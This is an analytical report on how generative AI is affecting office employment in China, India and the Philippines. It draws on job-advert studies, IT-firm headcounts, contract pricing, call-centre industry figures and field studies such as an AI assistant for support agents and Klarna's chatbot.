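China is a useful comparison because its central bank was cutting interest rates while the Federal Reserve was raising them. A study of Chinese online job adverts from 2018 to 2024, cited by the World Bank, found notable displacement by generative AI. The losses were greatest for entry-level jobs, high-wage jobs and highly educated workers, especially in large, wealthy cities.

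These groups overlap. A first programming job in Shanghai, for example, is entry-level but well paid and requires a degree. If the result holds, it is worrying for countries that hope to create more jobs like that. It also differs from the result in South Asia, where adverts requiring only secondary education fell most.

The finding needs caution, because the paper the World Bank cites for it, by Liu, Wang and Yu, is about American adverts. The date of ChatGPT's release is also a poor dividing line for China, where most people use other AI systems. China's property slump could also explain a fall in hiring there, although higher interest rates can't.

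In a separate, much larger study, *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined 752.6 million adverts from China's five leading recruitment platforms, covering January 2022 to June 2026. They used a language model to extract 44,479 distinct tasks from the adverts and scored how far AI could take over each one. Occupations made up mostly of tasks exposed to AI lost a growing share of all adverts.

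Exposed tasks declined more slowly than exposed occupations. On the scale Chen and colleagues use, the link between exposure and decline was −1.33 for occupations and −0.83 for broad groups of tasks. A task can survive when the occupation best known for it shrinks, because other jobs involve it too. If companies advertise for fewer bookkeepers, for example, office managers may still have to keep accounts. In the occupations that employers kept advertising, the mix of tasks hardly changed. The advertisements showed no sign of the shift that the theory of jobs as bundles of tasks might suggest, in which companies remove the tasks AI can do and leave people with the rest.

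Chen and colleagues stress that a weak economy could produce the same pattern. They also found that employers asked for more certificates and other credentials from late 2023. This supports the weak-economy explanation, because earlier research they cite found that employers raise their requirements when applicants are plentiful. But applicants would also be plentiful if AI were putting people out of work, so this result can't distinguish between the two explanations.

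Fang, Lin and Liu, in *AI and Labor Market Outcomes*, combined 1.6 million job adverts with a household survey and found that wages in China rose more where local demand for AI skills was higher. But the survey ends in 2022, so the result mostly reflects the years before generative AI.

### Indian adverts before ChatGPT

Evidence from India for the same earlier period points the other way. Copestake and colleagues studied adverts from 2010 to 2019 on a website that carried about 60 percent of India's online job postings. They treated an advert for AI skills, which then mostly meant machine learning, as a sign that the office that posted it was adopting AI.

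Demand for AI skills grew almost exponentially from 2016, mainly at the largest firms and in high-tech cities. Some occupations were more exposed than others to advances in machine learning, so Copestake and colleagues used the mix of jobs each office already had to avoid mistaking the office's growth for an effect of AI.

Copestake and colleagues found that adopting AI reduced an office's other hiring. In the version of the study they presented in June 2023, greater demand for AI skills lowered the growth of other vacancies by 3.6 percentage points and the growth of wage offers by 2.6 points. Both estimates depend on how much an office's demand for AI skills rose, so they don't mean that hiring across India slowed by that much.

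The 2024 version by Copestake and colleagues again found that labour demand within offices fell overall, even counting new AI jobs. Most of the fall was in skilled, managerial and analytical work. This contrasts with the later South Asian results, in which demand held up for jobs that need judgement but fell for call-centre work. One explanation is that machine learning could take over some of the work of analysts and managers, such as forecasting sales or assessing a loan, but couldn't write an email to a customer, as generative AI can.

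The study ends before the pandemic, so neither the hiring boom of 2021 nor the rise in interest rates can explain its results. It gives some independent support to the idea that AI can reduce office hiring in India, but it doesn't measure the effects of generative AI. Its results don't contradict Stapleton and O'Kane's finding that AI adoption increased offshoring in those years. Foreign companies could have sent more work to India while the Indian offices that adopted AI needed fewer people to do it.

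### What adverts leave out

Advert counts are an imperfect measure of hiring, because one advert for customer service staff may fill fifty places and another may fill none. Companies also post the same vacancy repeatedly. The 752.6 million Chinese adverts contain only 116 million different job descriptions, so each appeared about 6.5 times on average. This repetition made the decline look smaller. When Chen and colleagues counted each description once, the link between exposure and decline steepened from −1.33 to −1.76.

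The range of adverts collected can also change. The Chinese data grew from 30 million adverts in 2022 to 287 million in 2025, partly because the platforms' coverage expanded. Chen and colleagues therefore compare shares of adverts within each platform rather than raw totals. The World Bank warns that Lightcast's coverage of South Asia has also changed over time.

In poor countries most people find work without an online advert. About 90 percent of South Asian workers have informal jobs, which rarely appear on job sites. The results therefore can't support claims about employment in India as a whole. This gap matters less for exported office work, because the adverts come mostly from the cities and occupations where that work is concentrated. The South Asian and Chinese data don't include the Philippines, so they provide no evidence about Manila.

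Job adverts also provide data on hiring but not on departures. A clear fall in hiring may shrink the workforce only slightly, as with the multinationals that bought Copilot. If fewer people leave because jobs elsewhere have become scarce, employment may not fall at all, even though it is harder to get hired.

These data also undercount graduate hiring by India's largest IT firms, which have traditionally recruited many graduates directly from universities without posting a separate online advert for each place. A firm could therefore halve its campus recruitment, shutting thousands of graduates out of programming, with little visible change on a job site.

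## What has happened to office jobs in India?

India's five largest IT services firms had about 48,000 fewer employees in September 2026 than in March 2023. The whole decline came in the first year, before AI could do much programming on its own, and the firms have since added about 21,000 people. Headcount is therefore weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs. The prices clients now pay, the kinds of staff the firms keep and the number of graduates they hire are better evidence.

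### From the hiring boom to 2026

The five firms are Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra. During the pandemic, companies around the world moved more of their business online and paid Indian suppliers to help. India's whole tech industry added 445,000 jobs in the year to March 2022, according to Nasscom figures in Business Standard's *The great IT reset* (2026), and TCS took on more than 100,000 graduates.

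The five added 94,417 people between April and September 2022, according to ICRA, an Indian credit-rating agency. Their combined headcount then fell in each of the seven quarters from October 2022 to June 2024. The table combines ICRA's figures with later ones from Business Today (2024), IANS's *Top IT firms’ hiring turns negative as headcount falls over 7,000* and Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026).

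| Period | Net change at the five firms | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 to March 2023 | +85,555 | 94,417 added in the first half, 8,862 lost in the second |
| April 2023 to March 2024 | −69,167 | Infosys lost 25,994, Wipro 24,516 and TCS 13,249 |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | +12,718 | TCS and Infosys each added more than 6,000 |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | −7,389 | TCS lost 23,460, while the other four together gained about 16,000 |
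| April to September 2026 | +16,055 | TCS gained 13,537 |

The total number of employees added by India's top five IT companies in the year to March 2025 is slightly uncertain. Kannan (2025), in *Top 5 IT cos together add 11k employees in FY25*, gives 11,278, with Wipro losing 708 people. MIT Sloan Management Review India's *How India's IT Hiring Engine is Holding Up* reports that Wipro gained around 700, which would explain almost all of the difference between the totals.

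TCS accounts for much of the movement since then. It cut about 12,260 jobs in 2025, according to The Wire, or nearly 20,000, according to Business Standard. Its headcount fell by more than either figure, from 607,979 in March 2025 to 584,519 a year later, according to Zee Business' *Wipro Headcount*. The rest of the fall came from people who left and weren't replaced. No other Indian IT services firm has announced mass layoffs since generative AI became widespread, according to Reuters' *AI reshapes India’s IT services sector contracts* (Ishwarbharath B, Abhirami G and Suresh, 2026). But Infosys and Wipro each lost more people in the year to March 2024 than TCS did in the year of its layoffs. More than a tenth of the industry's staff leave every year, so a firm can shrink quickly just by hiring less.

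### Did headcount rise or fall in 2026?

Two reports from October 2026 seem to contradict each other. Business Standard reported that the five firms had added 16,055 people since April, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025. A day earlier, the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) had published data from the staffing firm Xpheno showing a 3 percent fall in headcount in 2026.

The figures cover different groups of workers. A company's headcount includes everyone on its payroll, including call-centre workers, accountants, trainees and salespeople in New York, while Xpheno's figure covers only IT and engineering roles at major tech companies. If a firm lost 100 software testers and hired 110 insurance-claims clerks, its headcount would grow even though its IT and engineering staff shrank.

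The reports also start counting from different months. Between January and March 2026, headcount fell by 8,440 at Infosys and by about 7,100 across the five firms combined, based on the changes listed in Inshorts' *How headcount at Indian IT majors changed in Q4*. Counting from January reduces the gain to about 8,900.

These differences probably don't explain the whole gap. The five firms employ roughly 1.5 million people. If four-fifths of them work in IT or engineering roles, a 3 percent fall would mean 36,000 fewer people in those roles. For total headcount to rise by 8,900, the firms' other staff, about 300,000 people, would have had to grow by about 15 percent in nine months, and nothing suggests that they did. Xpheno's figure may also cover other companies, or include new graduates later than company payrolls do.

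Even the payroll figure is uncertain. Gaurav Vasu, who runs the consultancy UnearthInsight, gave Business Standard a lower estimate, that the five had added 11,000 to 12,000 people in the half-year. By either count, most of the rebound is TCS replacing people it had lost. Its gain of 13,537 is 84 percent of the larger total and exceeds Vasu's entire estimate. TCS still had about 9,900 fewer employees in September than before the layoffs, with 598,056 in total. Infosys had only 551 more employees than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026). Wipro lost 6,716 people between July and September, according to the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy's *స్వల్పంగా తగ్గిన విప్రో లాభం* (2026).

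Graduate hiring helps explain how payrolls could grow while experienced people lost work. TCS took on 10,000 graduates, according to *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). Infosys hired 8,000 in the half-year and Wipro about 1,000, and HCLTech added 1,056 between April and June alone. Together the four firms hired at least 20,000 graduates, but their total headcount rose by at most 16,055. The number of experienced people who left must therefore have exceeded the number who joined by at least 4,000.

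Neeti Sharma of the staffing firm TeamLease Digital describes the same pattern in Business Standard, with layoffs exceeding replacement hiring mainly among people with five to 12 years' experience in software maintenance, manual testing and technical support. Sharma also says that IT hiring has fallen by 3 percent, while hiring for AI, cloud, cybersecurity and specialised engineering jobs is growing by about 16 percent a year. Her 3 percent figure is not comparable with Xpheno's, which refers to the number of people firms employ.

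### Revenue in rupees and in dollars

ANI's *HCLTech Workforce Declines 3,292 in Q1* (2026) reports that HCLTech's revenue rose 13.9 percent in the year to the April–June quarter of 2026, while its workforce shrank by 3,292 in the quarter. These figures are weak evidence that AI was letting the firm do far more work with fewer people. Indian IT firms earn mostly in foreign currencies but report their accounts in rupees, so their reported revenue rises whenever the rupee weakens. In dollars, TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech grew by only 1 to 3 percent that quarter, as Ishwarbharath B and colleagues report.

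Wipro's total revenue between July and September 2026 was 9 percent higher than a year earlier when measured in rupees, but its IT services revenue was only 0.3 percent higher when measured in dollars, according to IANS's *Wipro Q2 net profit falls to Rs 3,200 crore* (2026).

Revenue per employee better indicates whether firms need fewer people for each sale. It rose by 3 to 4 percent at TCS, Infosys and HCLTech in the year to March 2026 and fell at Wipro, according to Chaubey (2026), writing for the stockbroker Angel One. AI may have caused some of the rise, but firms also had fewer staff between projects, which raises revenue per employee without any new technology. Subcontractors also raise it because they do billable work but aren't counted as employees, and TCS says it has hired more of them.

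### What AI does to a contract

Under the old hourly billing model, a supplier that finished a job faster earned less. Clients now expect AI to make the work faster and want a share of the savings. Sandeep Kalra, who heads the mid-sized supplier Persistent Systems, told Reuters that clients were asking to pay 25 to 30 percent less for the same work. Sudhir Singh, who heads Coforge, another mid-sized supplier, told Business Standard that clients used to ask how many people a supplier could provide and now ask "how many people do I still need".

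The insurer from the earlier example pays $3 million a year for a team of 10 experienced engineers and 40 graduates, who cost the supplier $1.56 million. *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) gives the example of AI letting three engineers do the work of five. At that rate, the insurer's project needs 30 people instead of 50. If the supplier takes 20 graduates off the project and spends $100,000 a year on AI tools, its costs fall to $1.18 million, though how much it earns depends on its contract with the insurer.

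| Terms | Insurer pays | Engineers | Revenue per engineer | Supplier has left after pay and AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, paid by the hour | $3.00 million | 50 | $60,000 | $1.44 million |
| With AI, paid by the hour | $1.80 million | 30 | $60,000 | $0.62 million |
| With AI, fixed price for the finished work, 25 percent lower | $2.25 million | 30 | $75,000 | $1.07 million |
| With AI, cost saving split equally | $2.81 million | 30 | $94,000 | $1.63 million |

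If the insurer pays by the hour, a supplier that uses AI loses more than half of the money it had left for offices, sales and profit, so it would do better to hide the AI or not use it. If the insurer pays a fixed price for the finished work, the supplier keeps part of the saving and has a reason to use AI and cut the team. Its revenue then falls by 25 percent, while the number of engineers falls by 40 percent.

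The supplier can make up the lost $750,000 by finding new work, which would take 10 more engineers at $75,000 of revenue per engineer. Its revenue would then return to $3 million, but it would employ 40 engineers instead of 50, a fifth fewer than before.

Indian suppliers already have contracts of these kinds. TCS's chief executive, K. Krithivasan, told Reuters that about 80 percent of the company's contracts in finance, human resources and other business services now use measures of results. A person familiar with the matter said the share had doubled since late 2023. These services are only part of TCS's business, and the contracts may still have a fixed component. Cognizant, an American company with a large Indian workforce, agreed to share AI-related savings with Daimler Truck, according to people familiar with the terms.

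HCLTech took more risk in a 2025 deal to manage cloud computing for the German energy company E.ON. According to two people familiar with the agreement, HCLTech gets no payment in the first year, and later payments depend on efficiency gains and other results. On similar terms, the supplier in the example would spend $1.18 million before the insurer paid anything.

Some suppliers may be promising too much. Mohit Joshi, who runs Tech Mahindra, told analysts that competitors were assuming productivity gains of 70 to 80 percent over five to seven years and guaranteeing prices on that basis. If the supplier in the example had priced the work as if AI would remove 70 percent of it, the insurer would pay $900,000 for a project that cost the supplier $1.18 million. Joshi has an interest in calling competitors' bids irrational, but Infosys also says it has walked away from contracts that no longer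 made economic sense.

The new terms have not yet spread to most of the market. Biswajit Maity, an analyst at Gartner, told Dhruvaraj that clients were reopening contracts early more often because of AI, but that most of them were large companies able to measure the gains. This may help explain why revenue per employee rose by only 3 to 4 percent at the three large firms, compared with 25 percent in the example. Wipro says AI has saved it work equal to that of 20,000 employees, whom it moved to other jobs, according to Free Press Journal's *Wipro AI Initiatives Boost Productivity Equivalent To 20,000 Employees, Says CTO*. That would be about 8 percent of its workforce, but its revenue per employee fell in the year to March 2026.

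Krithivasan says new work has so far made up for what TCS loses to lower prices. The stockbroker Systematix expects lower prices to hurt the industry more in the near to medium term, even as demand for AI projects grows, according to webindia123's *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services* (2026). The rating agency Crisil forecasts little growth in revenue or staff this financial year or next, according to Sangeetha G's *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* (2026).

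### Fewer graduates now, fewer experienced engineers later

India's tech industry hired about 380,000 new graduates a year at its post-pandemic peak and now hires about 180,000, according to Nasscom figures in Business Standard. TCS's intake fell from more than 100,000 in the year to March 2022 to between 40,000 and 44,000 in later years. For the year to March 2027, it has made about 25,000 offers. Infosys is aiming for 20,000 graduates, and Wipro hopes to at least match the previous year's 7,500.

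Some of this fall is a return to normal after a boom. But TCS's intake kept falling after the boom ended, and AI now does much of the simple coding and testing that graduates used to start with. V. Balakrishnan, a former finance chief of Infosys, told Reuters that "the pyramid model is gone," meaning the model in which a few experienced engineers supervise many juniors.

The pyramid is still visible in the figures, however. The five firms' graduate hiring exceeds their total growth in headcount in 2026, and the industry as a whole hires about 180,000 graduates a year while its workforce grows by 135,000. Experienced people leaving the industry must therefore outnumber those joining it by about 45,000 a year. Some of them retired, emigrated or changed careers, so this isn't a count of layoffs, but it does suggest that the squeeze has reached people in mid-career as well as those looking for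 their first job. At multinationals that bought Copilot, by contrast, Raymond and Dillon found that the fall in hiring was concentrated among juniors.

Industry experts told CNA in *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs* (2026) that hiring fewer juniors today could leave firms short of experienced engineers later. About 13 percent of TCS's IT staff leave each year. At that rate, an intake of 100,000 graduates would give TCS about 32,000 engineers with eight years' experience, while an intake of 25,000 would give it about 8,000.

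One firm could avoid the shortage by hiring from its competitors, but the whole industry couldn't. The industry also can't easily catch up later, because an engineer can't gain eight years' experience in two years. But the shortage will matter only if firms still need that many experienced engineers in the 2030s. AI agents are getting better at senior engineers' work, so a firm that trained 100,000 graduates to do it could be wasting its money. Each firm also has a reason to let others pay for the training, since a trained engineer can leave for a rival. The industry could therefore train too few people even if every firm expected a shortage.

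### What else could explain the weak hiring

Over-hiring during the pandemic explains most of the fall between 2022 and 2024. The five firms lost about 80,000 employees over the seven quarters of decline, fewer than they had added in the previous six months. The decline also began in the quarter ChatGPT came out, too soon for AI to have caused it. But the correction for over-hiring should have ended by 2026, so it is a poor explanation for why hiring was still weak then.

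Cautious clients are a better explanation. ICRA attributed the industry's slower growth to cuts in spending on optional IT projects in its main markets, and analysts cited by The Wire blamed weak demand for poor hiring since 2022. The five firms added only 17 people in total between April and December 2025, and People Matters' *TCS to Wipro* listed tight client budgets and AI among the causes. Weak demand can't be the whole explanation, because some smaller rivals grew quickly. Between April and June 2026, Persistent's dollar revenue rose by 16 percent and Coforge's by about a third. The large firms are also struggling partly because having hundreds of thousands of employees no longer helps them win as many contracts.

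A client with a tight budget has good reason to mention AI when it asks for a lower price, so the effects of AI and weak demand are hard to separate even in a single negotiation. Spending on AI may also reduce the money available for IT services, even where AI automates no work. Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the Indian software company Zoho, blames weak hiring partly on the rising cost of AI and data centres, according to Entrepreneur India's *From TCS to TechM, Headcount Declines Echo Vembu’s IT Hiring Concerns*. IT services companies are making similar spending choices. HCLTech's board approved 35 billion rupees for AI data centres in the same quarter that the company's workforce shrank by 3,292.

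American visa policy probably explains less. Stricter rules have led Indian firms to use more subcontractors in the United States, which holds down their official headcount, according to Business Standard. But only about a tenth of India's software exports come from work at clients' sites. The larger effect may be on competition for jobs in India. *India's active tech talent demand hits 28-month low in June* (The Week, 2026) reports that job openings had dropped 14 percent in a month and that Indians returning from the United States could soon outnumber those leaving for it.

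AI is the most convincing explanation for which jobs are disappearing. AI does software maintenance, manual testing and basic technical support well, and a general cut in clients' budgets would not explain why hiring for specialised jobs is growing by 16 percent. No one knows how much AI has reduced the total number of jobs. Its share of the decline was probably small before 2025 and has grown since, as clients began to cite AI in demanding lower prices.

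### Jobs that move to the client's own office

Some of the work that TCS and its rivals have lost is still in India, at foreign companies' own offices, which are called global capability centres. If an American bank ends its contract with TCS and hires engineers at its own centre in Bengaluru, TCS's headcount falls but India may lose no jobs.

Nasscom's count covers the whole tech industry, including capability centres and smaller suppliers. In the year to March 2026 the industry added 135,000 people while the five largest firms lost 7,389, so other employers must have added about 142,000. If even a third of those jobs were at capability centres, the centres added more than six times as many jobs as the five firms lost. The one-third share is an assumption, because Nasscom's total doesn't separate the centres from suppliers such as Persistent and Coforge.

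IANS's *Indian IT sector's recruitment grows 10 pc annually* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Overall demand for tech work rose by 10 percent in a year, while entry-level jobs in IT declined. A capability centre that wants people who already know how banks work is little help to new graduates. The slowdown has also reached the centres. The Week describes weak hiring across every group of tech employers in June 2026, and the South Asian job adverts showed the largest slowdown at foreign multinationals' offices. The bank's own engineers in Bengaluru can also use the AI tools that reduced its need for TCS staff.

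### Accounting, banking, law and design

Office work outside the tech industry has no headcounts as regular as those of the five firms. The best overview is *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, a paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras by Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues (2026). It distinguishes jobs in which AI does most of the routine work and a person checks it from jobs in which a person leads and AI helps. Its examples come from published sources, conversations with practitioners and the researchers' own experience. They are not a representative sample, so they show how AI can change a job but not how many jobs have changed.

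| Work | What AI can do | What people still do | Evidence from India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | Read invoices, match bank records, prepare tax returns | Handle exceptions and approve filings | Software vendors report time savings, but no one has audited them |
| Auditing | Draft the figures | Certify the accounts | Professional rules allow only a chartered accountant to sign |
| Selling large loans and insurance | Call customers | Persuade them and close the sale | Practitioners report fewer sales when AI makes the call |
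| Legal support | Search case law, review contracts | Advise clients, argue in court | Examples from large law firms |
| Graphic design | Produce images and variations | Choose, correct and approve them | Comparisons of list prices |

In accounting, the law protects the job of the person who signs the accounts more than the jobs of those who prepare them. A chartered accountant with five assistants must still approve the figures, but may need only two assistants if software reads the invoices. The jobs that disappear are those in which future accountants would have learned the work, much as in the software industry.

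Banks may find it harder to replace salespeople than people who process documents. Ravindran and colleagues report that customers, especially older ones, still want to talk to a person before taking out a large loan or an expensive insurance policy. Debt collectors may also be harder to replace because they have to negotiate. This evidence comes from practitioners' accounts, and no one has published reliable figures on sales lost through automation.

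AI tools have cut the research done by paralegals and new lawyers at large Indian law firms, though the paper gives no number. Small practices have been slower to use them because the most reliable models are too expensive, which protects their junior staff as long as prices stay high.

A single graphic costs about 150 to 3,000 rupees from an Indian designer and less than 10 rupees from an AI image generator. But the AI price excludes the time someone spends describing the image, rejecting bad versions and fixing the chosen one. If that takes half an hour at a designer's usual rate of 300 to 2,000 rupees an hour, the AI graphic costs at least 150 rupees.

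The paper also states that an Indian call-centre worker costs four to five times as much per minute as professionally managed voice AI, but its figures are 8 to 20 rupees for the worker and 4 to 9 for the AI. At the midpoints of these ranges, the worker costs about twice as much, and the cheapest worker costs less than the most expensive AI. A client must also pay to connect the AI to its systems and keep some people for difficult calls, so its case for switching is much weaker if workers cost twice as much as the AI than if they cost five times as much.

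For advertising, film and other media work, Ravindran and colleagues rely mostly on evidence from other countries. Adobe, which sells generative AI tools, paid for a study that found the technology made creative teams 30 to 70 percent more productive at coming up with ideas. The study was based on interviews with 11 people at six organisations and provides almost no evidence about employment in Mumbai's studios or advertising agencies.

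In a 2026 survey by Cognizant and the education company Pearson, 750 human-resources leaders estimated that AI already does 37 percent of entry-level tasks in India, compared with 33 percent worldwide. Managers can easily misjudge how much of a junior employee's day AI has taken over, and both companies sell services to employers adapting to AI. The four-point gap could also come from differences in who answered the survey.

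Ravindran and colleagues also point to new jobs, such as engineers who work in a client's offices to adapt AI to its business, and people who design and check voice AI conversations. TCS and Coforge are already hiring such engineers. A 2025 roadmap from NITI Aayog projected that AI could create up to 4 million jobs in India within five years if the country invested heavily in training. That would be up to 800,000 a year, almost six times as many as the whole tech industry added in the year to March 2026.

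## What is happening to call-centre workers and online freelancers?

Philippine call centres added about 60,000 workers in 2025, even though AI could already answer many of their customers' questions. Online freelancers have done worse, with demand for some of their writing, coding and design work falling within months of ChatGPT's release. One likely reason is that clients can stop hiring freelancers sooner than they can end long call-centre contracts.

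### An AI assistant for support agents

The best-known study of generative AI in customer support took place mostly in the Philippines. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) followed 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. The company's customers were small American businesses, but 89 percent of the agents worked outside the United States. Some worked for the company and others for its outsourcing suppliers. An average chat took about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong.

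The AI assistant used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to suggest replies and find relevant technical documents. The suggestions were visible only to the agent, who could edit or ignore them. Its developer had trained the assistant on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents, so a new recruit often saw roughly what a good colleague would have typed.

The company introduced the assistant gradually because two trainers ran all the introductory sessions and a fixed budget limited the number of users. Managers also tended to send members of the same team to different sessions so that the team could keep answering customers. The share of the average team with the assistant rose from about 5 percent in October 2020 to about 70 percent by January 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare agents who had it with similar agents who were still waiting.

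Agents resolved 1.97 queries an hour before they got the assistant. It raised their output by 0.30 queries an hour, or 15 percent. A simple comparison gives 24 percent, which is too high because the first agents to get the assistant were already better than average and most agents improve with experience anyway. Chats became 8.5 percent shorter, and agents handled more of them at the same time. Customers were about as satisfied as before.

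Most of the gain went to weaker and newer agents. The least skilled fifth resolved 36 percent more queries an hour, while the most skilled fifth did not become measurably more productive and the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found signs that AI can disrupt the way top agents work.

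Agents seem to have learned from the suggestions as well as copied them. When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than before they got it. Breakdowns were rare, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

### Why helping novices can mean hiring fewer of them

Extra output from a novice reduces the number of agents a company needs as much as the same extra output from a veteran. Suppose a call centre has 1,000 agents, of whom 450 are new. In the study, new agents resolved about 1.8 queries an hour, and those with eight to ten months' experience resolved about 2.5. At those rates, the centre resolves 2,185 queries an hour. If AI brings the new agents up to 2.5 and the experienced agents get no faster, the centre can resolve the same number with 874 people, 126 fewer than before.

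The centre may not have to dismiss anyone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60 percent of contact-centre agents leave their jobs each year, which would be about 50 people a month here. If the centre stopped replacing them, it would shrink to 874 agents in less than three months. The people who lost out would be applicants, whom the assistant would have helped most and who don't appear in any count of layoffs.

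The assistant made newer agents less likely to quit. This suggests that it improved the job, but it also means fewer vacancies. If the centre's workforce shrank by 13 percent and its annual turnover fell from 60 to 50 percent, it would hire 437 people a year instead of 600. Vacancies would fall by 27 percent, about twice as much as the workforce.

This example assumes that the number of queries stays the same. If cheaper support brought in enough extra business, as in the employment rule, all 1,000 agents could keep their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think companies might hire more novices because AI makes them productive sooner, or might develop AI that replaces agents. They had no data on wages or on how many people the company wanted to hire, so the 15 percent gain in output doesn't show how the assistant affected jobs.

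Higher output also doesn't guarantee higher pay. Managers estimated that bonuses for meeting targets, such as the number of chats an hour, made up 20 to 40 percent of a typical agent's take-home pay. A faster agent earns more until the company raises the target. The best agents could lose the most. The assistant learned from their chats how to help everyone else, but it did little for their own output, and they would find it harder to stand out if the company based its targets on the new average.

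The technology in the study is also old. In 2020 and 2021, the AI assistant could suggest an agent's next message, but AI can now handle some chats and phone calls without an agent.

### The Philippines in 2026

The Philippine IT-BPM industry grew by 3.7 percent in 2025, to about 1.9 million workers, according to the economist JC Punongbayan's *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026). Contact centres accounted for most of the growth. Their trade association, the Customer Xperience Association of the Philippines, thinks AI has helped by creating new services and new kinds of jobs, as Quiambao (2026) reports in *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*.

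The growth rules out a collapse, but Punongbayan points out that hiring might have been stronger without AI. The total also doesn't show how many beginners found work. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports a 4 percent rise in hires, but this seems to be the increase in the total workforce, since 60,000 extra workers is 3.7 percent of the previous total. If turnover were near 60 percent, contact centres would have to recruit about a million people a year to stay the same size. If more of their existing staff stayed, they could recruit far fewer beginners and still grow.

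Industry revenue shows little sign so far of a large rise in output per worker. Revenue grew about 5 percent, from $38 billion in 2024 to $40 billion in 2025, but the workforce also grew, so revenue per worker rose only about 1.5 percent. If AI had made every agent 15 percent more productive and clients had paid the same price per query, revenue per worker would have risen by 15 percent. Either most agents did not become that much more productive, or clients received the savings through lower prices.

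The industry's own forecasts imply a bigger change. Its main trade body, the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines, once aimed for 2.5 million jobs by 2028 but has since cut its best-case forecast to 2.14 million. It forecasts industry revenue of $43.3 billion to $50.5 billion that year (Quiambao, 2026, *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*). The 2026 targets in the table come from Ayeng (2026), *IBPAP finalizing 2026 growth forecast*, which reported in June that the association was about to revise its outlook.

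| | Revenue | Workers | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, reported | $40 billion | 1.90 million | $21,100 |
| 2026, target | $42 billion | 1.97 million | $21,300 |
| 2028, best case | $50.5 billion | 2.14 million | $23,600 |

In the best case, revenue grows by about 8 percent a year and employment by about 4 percent. In the worst case, revenue reaches only $43.3 billion. If revenue per worker still reached $23,600, the industry would then need about 1.83 million people, fewer than it has now.

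Punongbayan sees the lower jobs forecast partly as a correction of an overambitious target, calculating that the industry would have had to grow by 9.6 percent a year to reach 2.5 million jobs, far faster than it grew in 2025. The cut therefore isn't proof that AI has already done damage. But the industry's aims have changed too. *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (Newsbytes.PH, 2026) reports that Jack Madrid, the association's outgoing head, said its strategy had moved from adding staff to building skills for AI and higher-value work. In September, the Chinese-language Philippine newspaper 菲律宾商报 reported expected revenue of $45 billion in 2027, with AI raising output without extra staff (*2027年行業收入將達450億美元 IT-BPM行業靠AI實現增效不增人*, 2026). "Growth without jobs", the subtitle of Ammachchi's *The Philippine Paradox* (2026), is wrong about 2025 but could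 describe 2027 if that forecast is right.

The government is still promoting new call-centre jobs. In July, the Department of Trade and Industry announced that the Canadian firm NQX planned to invest 632 million pesos and hire 725 people as it expanded outside Metro Manila, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Canadian BPO firm plans P632-M expansion in PH, eyes new provincial sites* (2026). Those hires equal about 1 percent of the jobs contact centres added in 2025. The department and the trade associations, none of which represents the agents, want to attract foreign clients and investors, so they have reason to stress growth.

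Punongbayan worries most about people looking for their first job. He cites an August 2026 study from Stanford University, which found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 had lagged in occupations exposed to AI, mostly because companies were hiring fewer of them. The study doesn't establish that AI caused the lag. In the Philippines, American policy will make the cause of any similar slowdown even harder to identify. A bill in Congress and proposals from the Federal Communications Commission would discourage companies from using call centres abroad, and clients may postpone expansion in Manila before any new rule takes effect.

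### AI that answers the phone

Voice AI threatens call centres more directly than a tool that suggests replies does. Ravindran and colleagues report that voice AI in India increasingly handles password resets, order queries and payment reminders. In the price guides they collected, managed voice AI costs roughly half as much as an Indian agent, and some basic voice software costs less than 30 cents an hour before setup and support.

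Several of the guides come from companies that sell voice AI, so they are more reliable as evidence that AI has become a serious competitor on simple calls than as evidence of how much a particular bank would save.

Simple calls may also make up a smaller share of the work than of the calls. Ravindran and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast by Gartner that AI agents will resolve 80 percent of common customer-service problems without a person by 2029, but cut operating costs by only about 30 percent. The savings are smaller partly because companies will have to pay for the AI, and probably also because common problems tend to be quick to resolve, which leaves people with the long and expensive conversations.

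### Klarna and its outsourced agents

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, introduced a customer-service chatbot with OpenAI in early 2024. In its first month, the chatbot handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. According to Fortune (2024), Klarna said the chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time staff.

If the remaining third of the chats had been just as demanding, 350 people could have handled them. But PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reported that Klarna was still using "a few thousand" outsourced agents more than a year later. Some of them presumably dealt with phone calls and disputes, and the chatbot's conversations took less than two minutes to resolve on average. If Klarna had 3,000 agents left, the chatbot was doing only about a fifth of the total work, even though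 it handled two-thirds of the chats.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said customers should always be able to reach a person, and admitted that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, according to CX Today. Klarna's chatbot was still handling two-thirds of inquiries when the company began testing its new human service, Customer Experience Dive reported, so Ravindran and colleagues go too far in treating Klarna as an example of a company reversing automation.

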